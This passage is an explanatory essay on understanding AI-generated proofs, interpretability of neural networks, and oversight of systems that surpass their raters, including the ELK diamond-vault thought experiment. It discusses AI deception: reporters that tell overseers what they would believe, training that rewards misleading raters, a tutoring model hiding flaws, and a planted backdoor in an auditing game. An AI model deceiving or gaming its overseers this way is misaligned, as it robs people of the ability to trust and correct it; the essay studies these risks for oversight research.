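The most important of these ideas is the fractional certificate. For a function that gives a yes-or-no answer, it assigns a weight to each bit of a particular input so that any set of flips that changes the answer has a total weight of at least 1. Suppose the function returns yes when most of three bits are 1. If the bits are 1, 1 and 1, at least two must flip to change the answer, so a weight of ½ on each bit is enough, for a total weight of 1.5. If the bits are 1, 1 and 0, flipping either 1 changes the answer, so each 1 needs a weight of 1,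 for a total weight of 2.

The proof shows that functions with cheap certificates must have an influential bit:

largest influence ≥ 4 × A × B

A is the sum of 1 divided by the cost for each input where the answer is yes, divided by the total number of inputs. B is calculated the same way from the inputs where the answer is no. In the example, four of the eight possible inputs give yes, one at a cost of 1.5 and three at a cost of 2, so A is (1/1.5 + 3/2) ÷ 8, or about 0.27. B has the same value, so some bit must have an influence of at least 0.29. Every bit actually has an influence of 0.5, because a bit decides the majority whenever the other two differ.

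Blanc and colleagues point out that the proof uses the polynomial's low degree only once, to show that the polynomial has small certificates. The rest of the argument works for any bounded function with small certificates, whatever its degree. A mathematician who knows this can see where else the method might apply. All of this was already in the proof that Lean accepted, but no one could learn it just from knowing that Lean had accepted the proof.

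Others were soon able to use part of the proof. On 10 November, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) proved the conjecture differently in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They needed only a special case of the inequality about certificates, and gave their own proof of it.

This proof was probably easier to understand than most. Its methods are elementary and build on ideas specialists already knew, and Turturean had edited the paper himself. The Unique Games proof relied on a strange new construction, and its readers had to start from a badly written manuscript.

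### The legibility problem

Several leading specialists needed about a month to understand part of one of OpenAI's 372 results. If each result took four specialists a month, understanding the whole release would take 124 years of expert work. The successful attempts took about 1,100 hours of computing. Many people could share the work, but more results would arrive before they finished. About three weeks after the release, an OpenAI model refuted another well-known conjecture in computer science, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

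Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes a similar danger for all of science. AI systems might express their discoveries in concepts that people don't share, or write them up for other AI systems, and produce far more than any human institution could absorb. The discoveries would be useless, because they have to pass through laboratories, hospitals and regulators before they benefit anyone. The essay predicts that the problem will get worse when AI systems form their own research communities. It cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents stopped using English. Moltbook is only weak evidence because, as the essay acknowledges, it is a long way from science.

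According to 72news.ru, the physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects that computers will soon solve physics problems in ways that physicists can't understand. He considers this unacceptable because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles.

People can use a discovery before they understand it, as they have used the diabetes drug metformin for more than 70 years. An Asimov Press essay argues that metformin is different because it came from a long series of human experiments, whereas a discovery by AI might not. But doctors could test a drug that an AI proposed in the same kind of trial without knowing why the AI chose it, so the essay goes too far in claiming that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret. Its argument is more convincing when AI proposes thousands of drugs, because doctors can't run trials of them all and would need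 some way to choose among them.

The example of metformin doesn't answer Krenn, who wants understanding for its own sake. He hopes for tools, perhaps neural networks, that break incomprehensible solutions into manageable pieces. The two proofs give this hope some support, because Moshkovitz and Blanc's team both used publicly available models to help them understand the work of unreleased ones. But smaller steps aren't enough, since a Lean proof consists of very small steps and is usually harder to follow than ordinary mathematical writing. Blanc and colleagues' four steps help because each is an idea that specialists can connect to something they know. In 50 years, nobody has found such ideas for the hundreds of cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, so some theorems may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

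People may also come to understand a result as they use it, as Huffstutler and colleagues seem to have done. But AI systems can use results too. Turturean's model improved its own bound by working further with the intermediate results of its proof. Aaronson thinks mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understood them, but notes that people could also let AI both understand and apply them. Mathematics could then produce more theorems than ever while making little progress by Thurston's standard.

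How companies release results affects whether anyone wants to explain them. OpenAI published its manuscripts for anyone to interpret, which Aaronson fears could turn explanation into a race with little credit or enjoyment. The Association for Human Mathematics, a campaign group, urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. That same week, two computer scientists, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, announced record-breaking algorithms based on a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. Anthropic had paid them to write a clearer version before the announcement. This gave readers a better explanation, but a private company chose who wrote it. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that people may abandon a field if they see only a stream of finished theorems.

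### The model's workings or its writing

Moshkovitz's complaints were mostly about how the paper was written. If a human mathematician had scattered the main claims across a paper and cited irrelevant work, readers would have asked for a better draft. The same request should work for many machine proofs, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations. Asimov Press also distinguishes legibility from the study of what happens inside neural networks, and recommends building AI systems whose job is to explain discoveries.

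Better writing can be enough to make a proof understandable, because the proof already contains everything needed to establish the theorem. The network that helped Davies and colleagues with knots produced only predictions, so they had to find out which inputs those predictions depended on. Blanc and colleagues' guide is useful even if the model found the proof differently from how the guide presents it, because readers can check each of the guide's claims.

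Interpretability could still help mathematicians learn how a model finds its proofs, such as why it tried the strange code in the Unique Games proof or how it recognises a promising approach. Written records provide some of this information. Turturean used the records of his run to work out when the model first proposed and first proved each main statement. The model proposed the inequality about certificates first, but proved it only after proposing and proving two more technical statements. It seems to have chosen its goal early and then looked for the tools to reach it. The records may not show why it chose that goal, but its activations might.

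In most sciences, improving the writing would be less useful and could do harm. If an AI recommends an experiment and gives its reasons, no program like Lean can confirm that those reasons support the recommendation. A clearer explanation would be easier to believe whether or not it was true, so scientists would still have to test its claims. If a model only makes predictions, there is no argument to rewrite, so Krenn's physicists would have to examine the model itself or find their own explanation that makes the same predictions.

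## Concepts without human words, and whether stronger models are harder to interpret

If Krenn's physicists look inside a model, they may find that its predictions depend on quantities no physicist has named. They will face this problem more often if models get harder to interpret as they get stronger. The best-known guess about how a model's strength affects its interpretability comes from Chris Olah, who was leading interpretability research at OpenAI in 2019. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it that year in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. He wrote the post after long discussions with Olah, but warned that it gave only his own interpretation of Olah's views.

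### A curve that rises and then falls

If we plot how easy models are to interpret against how strong they are, the curve starts high, with simple models such as linear regression. A linear regression might predict a house's price by multiplying its floor area and its age by fixed numbers and adding the results, and anyone can read those numbers. The curve then drops. Olah explains that modest neural networks lack the capacity for the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones. A small image classifier might contain a unit that responds to most dogs, some wolves and a few brown rugs. Stronger networks have room for a proper concept of a dog, so the curve climbs again until about human level. After that it falls, because the models start using concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people.

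The predicted rise in interpretability was based on Olah's experience with image classifiers. He found the concepts in InceptionV1, from 2014, clearer than those in AlexNet, a weaker network from 2012. Hubinger gives no example of a model beyond the peak, so the predicted decline was a guess.

Models in the valley and models beyond the peak are hard to interpret for different reasons. The confused concepts in the valley are hard to describe because they follow no neat rule, while an alien concept beyond the peak may have a short, exact definition that people haven't come across. For example, physicists had no word for entropy before the 1860s, but students now learn the concept in a few weeks.

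The length of explanations is a separate obstacle. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts describes a pessimistic view that he wants to answer: as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them become too complex to be useful. Olah accepts that explanations will be long. He imagines translating a network into computer code that people could still read, though it might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Readers could divide up a long explanation written in familiar terms, as programmers do with Linux, but each of them would still have to learn any unfamiliar concept.

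Hubinger thinks the curve falls only because a human does the interpreting, and that a person working with capable AI assistants might still be able to interpret stronger models. That could help with oversight if the assistants are reliable. It would help less with learning, because a concept that only the assistants understand is still in M−H, the knowledge that machines have and people don't.

The conjecture is also hard to test because it includes no method for placing a model on the horizontal axis. An image model may distinguish dog breeds better than most people but count chairs worse than a child. If its features are hard to understand, it could be in the valley or past the peak.

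### Whether people and machines arrive at the same concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect fewer alien concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to know whether a balloon will burst needs only a few numbers, such as the pressure inside it. The movements of individual molecules mostly cancel out and make no difference to anything far away. Any system that learns to predict how balloons behave, whether a person or a neural network, therefore has a reason to calculate the pressure. If most of the world is like this, very different learners should arrive at many of the same concepts.

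AlphaZero fits the hypothesis, since it learned about king safety without seeing a human game. But chess is a simple domain where people and programs pursue the same goal under the same rules. In more complex domains, which details matter depends on what a system is trying to predict and how much it can calculate. Forecasters use the concept of a cold front partly because nobody can keep track of the air above every square kilometre, and a model that can may have less use for the concept.

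Even if the hypothesis is true, people may not yet have all the natural concepts. Pressure was a useful summary of a gas long before anyone defined it. A superhuman system could find more such summaries, which would be new to people but fairly easy to learn.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024), named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, proposes that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of that reality. The researchers took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia, showed the pictures to vision models and gave the captions to language models. For each item, they listed the other items that produced the most similar activations in a model, and then measured how much a vision model's list overlapped with a language model's. The overlap was greater for better language models, although neither kind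 of model had learned from the other.

But the highest overlap was only about 0.16. If each list contains ten items, the two lists share 1.6 on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this agreement is strong or weak. They also compared models only with one another. Two models could converge on concepts that no person has, or they could converge because people took all the photographs and wrote all the captions.

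Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, dispute that larger models will end up sharing people's concepts. They expect the gap to widen as models improve past human level, because those models will have to do things people can't. They accept that the overlap grew as language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing useful code, but models were still catching up with people then. They add that even concepts people and machines seem to share will usually differ in detail. Models also react to adversarial examples, small changes to an input that mean nothing to a person but drastically change the output, and nobody yet knows how to reason about why this happens.

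Adversarial examples are good evidence that human and model concepts overlap only partly. Superhuman performance is weaker evidence, because a system can outperform people through computing power alone, as a calculator does. Hewitt and colleagues use AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of a concept people still don't understand, but a recent KataGo network treats that move as an ordinary candidate. Grandmasters' study of AlphaZero's lines provides some evidence that a stronger system can have concepts people lack, and that people can learn some of them.

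### How well people understand the features of vision models

Researchers can measure part of Olah's curve by showing people a model's features and testing whether they understand them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision models this way. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models trained on captioned images or on images alone.

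The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations, which gave 3,840 features for the smallest model and 7,680 for each of the others. They then chose 559 photographs of different kinds of object and, for each one, took the three features that mattered most to the model's classification. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active, and an artificial image generated to activate it as much as possible.

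Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Let p be the share of the photograph's pixels where the feature is weaker than at the click, and m the share where it is weaker than its average over the photograph. A click where the feature is stronger than average scores:

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

If the feature is below its average in 70% of the photograph and someone clicks where it is stronger than in 91% of the photograph, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 ÷ 0.3 = 0.85. The researchers meant 0.5 to represent chance, but random clicks would average 0.40 with this feature, so the score is slightly too low for features that are active in only a small area.

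Other participants described features in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. After excluding careless participants, they had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | What it learned from | Pointing score (out of 100) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
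| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is the same size. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last on both measures in the table. They evidently found some explanations clear even when they didn't understand what the features responded to.

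Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's performance is only weakly related to its interpretability, but their data don't establish this. The correlation between a model's pointing score and its accuracy at classifying images was −0.48. Performance at dividing an image into objects and background had correlations of −0.54 to −0.77 with the three measures of interpretability. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. Better models could be considerably less interpretable, and a study this small might not detect it. However, performance on a third task, telling which parts of an image belong to the same object, had almost no correlation with interpretability.

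The researchers suggest that the foundation models may do well partly because they have developed "superhuman" features, which work but people can't readily make sense of. Their results also suggest a more ordinary reason that these features are hard to interpret. How tightly a feature was confined to one part of an image strongly predicted the pointing scores (a correlation of 0.91), and foundation models tend to have features that spread over large areas and mix an object with its surroundings. A feature that responds to boats, grey water and low cloud together is hard to point at, but people can still understand it. DINOv3's training encourages features confined to small areas, and people found it much easier to interpret than DINOv2, although it is one of the most capable models in the study.

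In an earlier comparison of nine vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) also found that more capable models were not necessarily more interpretable. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models after replacing the strongly activating images with almost uninformative ones. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but participants still scored 60% on one model and nearly 54% on the other because they could rule out the wrong image. Adjusting for this put the model that had originally scored 80% ahead of the one that had scored 83%. Impressions such as Olah's of AlexNet and InceptionV1 may also depend on how people examine the models.

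### Cammarata's case that networks are already clean

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, supports a more hopeful view of large models. It concerns single neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. Researchers had long found that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard explanation, which Cammarata had helped to develop, was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, which causes little trouble if the concepts rarely occur together. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

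The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked again and concluded that it detects V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron learns one thing and then extends it to related things. One neuron in a language model learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some Bengali text and apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

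*I Can See Everything* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the essay's main figures, which come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, while 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters. He also finds that neurons in bigger models have narrower functions, which makes them easier to recognise. If that is right, Olah's curve keeps rising well beyond the models that inspired it.

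Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of them. With current AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Sampling error could account for only about four percentage points, so the change must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Mowshowitz warns that comparing the 1.7% with the 90% would be even worse, since those figures also come from different models.

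Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the looser standard, among other things. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that he found the work interesting but no major change to the overall picture, and that several of Cammarata's examples still looked like mixtures to him. The number of meanings a neuron has depends on how readily an interpreter groups its uses together. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes an automated method that breaks a neuron's behaviour into simple conditions and then clusters them. In one layer of a Llama model, a version of the method found about five clusters per neuron. Because the method looks for separate meanings and Cammarata looks for a common one, the method is likely to split a neuron's uses more often, and Cammarata is likely to group them more often.

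A better test is whether a description predicts how the neuron will respond to something new. "V-shaped things" does better on this test if someone proposes it before discovering that the neuron ignores snails than if the interpreter keeps adjusting it after each surprise. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts how, in earlier work on sparse autoencoders, features that seemed to have precise meanings turned out to be vague when researchers examined them more closely. One feature they had taken to mean "God" could be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text unrelated to religion.

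Nanda also objects that understanding some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, even if every description is accurate. The Hindustan Times gives the hypothetical example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a plan might depend on hundreds of neurons at once. Cammarata replies in effect that each explanation constrains the others, as in a crossword, so the work gets easier as more of the network is explained. Hewitt and colleagues are sceptical of exhaustive maps. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't understand how it produces the worm's behaviour.

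Cammarata calls his conclusion a working hypothesis and has promised a companion paper with the technical details. His employer sells interpretability tools, so other groups' attempts to repeat the audit will be especially useful. They can try because Qwen3-32B is freely available.

### Large models and superhuman ones

Both sets of results are about models that are larger or more capable than earlier ones, which does not make them superhuman at a stated task. Colin and colleagues tested features on photographs of everyday things such as traffic lights and turtles, which most adults recognise as well as any model does. An audit of a language model's neurons covers whatever the model learned from its training text, nearly all of which some human can understand. A model could be easy to interpret on that material but very hard to interpret on the few tasks where it surpasses experts.

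The 90% figure is particularly poor evidence about alien concepts, because a pole counts towards it only if someone could describe it. An alien concept would probably be among the 2–4% of poles that remain unexplained, which is 20,000 to 40,000 poles in a model with a million. Most of these may be noise, or confused concepts like those in Olah's valley. An alien idea could also consist of familiar parts. AlphaZero's bishop move combined provoking a pawn with sacrificing a queen, and a list of its neurons' meanings might have included both without showing that AlphaZero combined them.

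Cammarata shows that a concept can be familiar to people even if they have no word for it. One neuron he describes tracks the feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but most readers will recognise it from the description.

Chess would allow a more direct test of Olah's curve. Researchers could take versions of a network such as Leela Chess Zero from different stages of its training, from beginner to far above any grandmaster, and train a sparse autoencoder on each. Strong players would study positions where a feature was active and predict whether it would be active in new ones. If Olah is right, their accuracy should rise as the network approaches their level and fall after it passes them. The probes that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero can't settle this, because they can detect only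 known human concepts.

If accuracy did fall, the players would need a way to learn the unfamiliar features. Researchers have proposed two methods that use a language model's ability to talk.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues think people and machines should deal with a missing concept as people usually do, by coining a new word, or neologism, for it. They argue that a good word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth reusing. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" conveys too little. A word is also easier to combine with other words than a description is. Someone who described a house in a sentence every time would find it awkward to talk about houseboats and courthouses.

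A new label may also protect researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call the neuron's concept sentiment_M (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

Their method relies on how language models read. A model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and does all its later calculations with those lists. The researchers add a new word, w, to the vocabulary and give it an embedding, E. They then collect prompts containing w, each with one answer that shows the concept (the chosen answer) and one that doesn't (the rejected answer). Training solves this problem:

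choose E to minimise the average of L(prompt containing w, chosen answer, rejected answer)

L gets smaller as the model assigns more probability to the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Training changes only the numbers in E, so the model behaves exactly as it did before unless a user types the new word. Users can put that word anywhere in an ordinary sentence.

Hewitt and colleagues first tried this with length. They asked Gemma, a small Google model, to ensure that its answers were between 400 and 600 words long, or between 600 and 1,000. None of its answers to the test prompts met these limits. They then replaced "ensure" with a new word, whose training examples paired answers of the right length with answers of the wrong length. Many more of Gemma's answers then met the limits.

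Their next word stood for diversity. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote several different answers to each prompt, and training taught Gemma to prefer the next answer in the series to the one before it. The researchers tested the word with a game in which Gemma had to guess a secret whole number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random finds the number within ten guesses with this probability:

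1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 69%

Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of being right. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chances rose sharply.

These experiments show that a new word can give people better control over a model, but not that people can learn from the model, because length and diversity are human concepts that the researchers were teaching to Gemma. Only the last experiment used a word for a concept that came from Gemma. Gemma wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers trained the word, good_M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for "extremely good_M" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". Gemma refused when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, and refusals were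 often its lowest-scoring answers.

This shows something about Gemma's standards, but it is far from a superhuman concept. Gemma is no better than a cook at judging a tiramisu recipe, and the difference in scores was modest. The researchers also had to read the answers to work out what the word meant, much as Go players studied a program's moves. Training a word for an idea in M−H would require pairs of answers that differ in that idea. AlphaZero's search supplied such pairs for chess, but a language model's answers aren't already ranked.

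In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later made the words easier to interpret by asking the model to describe them in ordinary English. They trained words for concepts such as flattery and wrong answers, then tested each description by putting it into prompts in place of the word. If a description of the flattery word makes the model flatter people about as much as the word does, the description has captured something that affects the model's behaviour.

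The researchers' check also turned up what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that make the model behave as the new word does, although a person would see no connection. For a word they had trained to produce very short answers, one such synonym was "lack". A description can therefore pass the check by producing the right behaviour in the model, even though a human reader would take it to mean something else. To find out whether a description teaches people anything, researchers would have to test whether people who have read it can recognise new examples of the concept.

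### A model that adapts to its learner

Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines couldn't ask it questions, and it had no way to detect what they had misunderstood. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using language models to make this kind of exchange possible. In agentic interpretability, the model helps explain itself by conversing with a person, keeping track of what that person knows, and using this to choose what to explain next. The person gains a better understanding of the model in the process. The researchers contrast this with inspective methods such as probes, in which the model is only an object of study.

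The proposal draws on Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of what a learner can do only with help. A child who can add single digits may be able to add 27 + 15 if someone shows her how to carry the one. She doesn't need help with 2 + 3, and she can't do calculus yet even with help. Good teaching stays inside the zone, which moves outwards as she learns.

Hewitt and colleagues use the same idea to judge which machine concepts are worth naming. A word for a concept far outside everyone's zone would be useless, since nobody could learn what it meant. They also object to breaking a network into its smallest components, partly because doing so takes no account of what a person could understand.

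Suppose a model has found an unfamiliar pattern in how proteins fold, and a biologist wants to understand it. The model might first ask her to predict how three proteins will fold. If she gets two right but misses the one with a metal atom at its centre, the model can skip what she already knows and show her two proteins that differ only in that atom. It then asks for another prediction, and if she fails again, it tries an easier comparison. Someone writing a printed explanation would have to guess in advance where she would get stuck.

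Researchers could inspect the model during the conversation. Kim and colleagues imagine open-model surgery, in which researchers switch off or strengthen parts of a model while asking it to explain what has changed. The intervention would provide evidence that doesn't come from the model's own account.

It is hard to measure how well any of this works, because the learner's replies are part of the method. Two biologists would have different conversations with the same model, and neither could repeat hers without remembering the first. One option is to have one group of people talk to a model that adapts to them while another spends the same time reading the model's best fixed explanation. Both groups would then take a test that doesn't involve the model, such as predicting how new proteins fold. A model could also play the learner, like Schut and colleagues' student networks. This would be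 cheaper than testing people but wouldn't show whether a person could learn the same thing.

The approach also assumes that the model can put its concepts into words. AlphaZero can't talk, and a language model explaining its play might produce the plausible but unfaithful commentary that Lipton warned about. A language model explaining itself may have a similar problem if it can't access the knowledge it used for a task when it describes what it did. This matters less for learning than it might seem, since the biologist can test what she was told on real proteins.

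Kim and colleagues admit that their approach trades some completeness for interaction. The model explains what seems useful to the learner and may never mention the rest. They also say that the approach depends on a cooperative model, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work where a model may be deceptive. A model that can predict exactly what a learner understands could also predict which false statements she would fail to notice. It could use this to teach her about protein folding or to hide a flaw from her, and she would have trouble telling which it was doing from the conversation alone.

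## Oversight when the overseer cannot judge the answer

A biologist who suspects that a model's answer about a protein is misleading can make the protein and see how it folds. People who oversee AI systems often have no such test. Developers commonly ask people to rate a language model's answers, then train the model to produce the kinds of answers that were rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

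Once a system surpasses its raters, they will misjudge some of its answers, and training will reward it for whatever misled them. Suppose people rate answers to 100 questions and are wrong about 10 of them. A system that always gives the right answer gets their approval 90 times, while a system that gives whatever answer they will believe gets their approval 100 times. Even if the raters made no mistakes, both systems would score 100, so the ratings would not favour the honest one. The argument from oversight concludes that overseers need evidence that doesn't depend on judging the system's answers, and the system's internal workings are an obvious place to look for it.

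The argument applies even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A student who learns only from marks will learn whatever earns marks, including the examiner's errors. The argument has little force when people can easily check answers, as they can with a proof in Lean, and matters most for advice and plans whose consequences they can't see or follow.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI does it. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for the actions that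 lead to the best-rated ones.

People can't follow many of these plans, so they judge them by the video. A plan that stops a thief and a plan that lets the thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake may produce the same video and get the same rating. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

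If a predictor correctly forecasts that a camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft because someone has tampered with the camera, the tampering must affect the predictor's calculations somewhere. Information about the tampering is then latent knowledge, which a model holds internally but does not report. Christiano and colleagues consider training a reporter, an added part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would work. She needs to understand much less than a physicist who wants to learn about the world from the information the predictor holds.

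To train the reporter, people need questions they can already answer. They could let a much weaker AI run the vault, so that they understand everything that happens. They would then hope a reporter trained on these easy cases also answers truthfully in hard ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

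| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answers. People produced the training answers by watching videos, and the human simulator imitates that process. If people mislabelled a few videos, the simulator would copy their mistakes and score higher than the translator.

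In the table, only the translator's answers vary when the video stays the same, so developers could try rewarding reporters for varied answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video, which would make its answers more varied but no more truthful.

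The human simulator has access to the predictor's internal calculations but makes almost no use of them. Overseers therefore need both access to a model's internals and some reason to think that whatever reads those internals is reporting what they contain.

Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, and they reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. They still find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already does the difficult part, which is modeling the situation. Their thought experiment shows that overseers could not tell whether a reporter was translating or simulating them by testing it on any number of questions they can already answer. It does not show that real systems will learn to simulate their overseers.

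### Better-informed judges

Developers could try to improve the judges before looking inside the system. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer thinks of only three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated the observer would be penalized for contradicting the operator's label. But a reporter that checked for all 100 flaws would pass, and it would still miss an attack based on some property of transistors that no human knows about.

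Other AI models could help people judge. In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Other proposals break a question into smaller ones until a person can judge each piece. These methods have the advantage over interpretability that they work with human concepts from the start and don't require anyone to decode activations. But they depend on judges who can resist a persuasive but false case. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters, suggest that this may be hard, although the people in those chats had no second model to point out flaws in the first one's arguments. Christiano and colleagues describe a difficulty that remains even if the models helping the judge are honest. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may cost much less than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does.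 If so, models able to teach people everything a system knows could cost far more than the system itself, and developers might not pay for them.

Christiano and colleagues also consider searching directly for the model of the world that makes the best predictions and having people adopt it. That model may not contain anything called a diamond. A person might think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the model records only what is at each point in space. Translating between these two is easy, because someone can look up which points lie inside the vault. But if the model's concepts are as unfamiliar as those that Olah expects beyond human level, the owner might be unable to find her diamond in it, even though it predicts the future very well.

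The Alignment Research Center's later proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to. The method is to look for anomalies in how the model reaches a prediction. Ordinarily, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because a diamond is in front of the camera. If it makes the same prediction for some other reason, the owner has grounds for suspicion even if she can't say what the reason is. She would presumably also get false alarms, because a clever new way to protect the diamond would look unusual too.

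### Amodei's case for a brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that many of the risks of AI come from people's ignorance of how it works. He writes that ordinary software does things because someone programmed it to, whereas developers only set the conditions in which a language model grows. Training could therefore produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. He compares testing for deception by talking to a model with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer may reveal something but isn't reliable.

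Amodei thinks this ignorance also keeps people from agreeing about the danger. Since researchers can't catch a model planning to deceive them, they have only theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable. Better tools could show whether the danger is real.

Amodei's long-term aim is something like a brain scan for AI that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including deceptive tendencies and ways around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct what they found and scan it again. Anthropic's stated goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei was more cautious about the full scan, saying he would bet that it would arrive within five to ten years. He feared that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before anyone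 could scan them properly.

When Amodei wrote the essay, Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% of the concepts. Amodei's company also has a commercial interest in the field, and he says openly that it will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations.

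With 2027 almost here, other researchers are still unsure whether the goal is within reach. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree with Amodei that behavioural tests are not robust against sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. But they write that it isn't clear whether current methods of studying a model's mechanisms are suitable or sufficient for dealing with these failures.

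### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well an audit works if they know what it should find. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes one such test, the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong.

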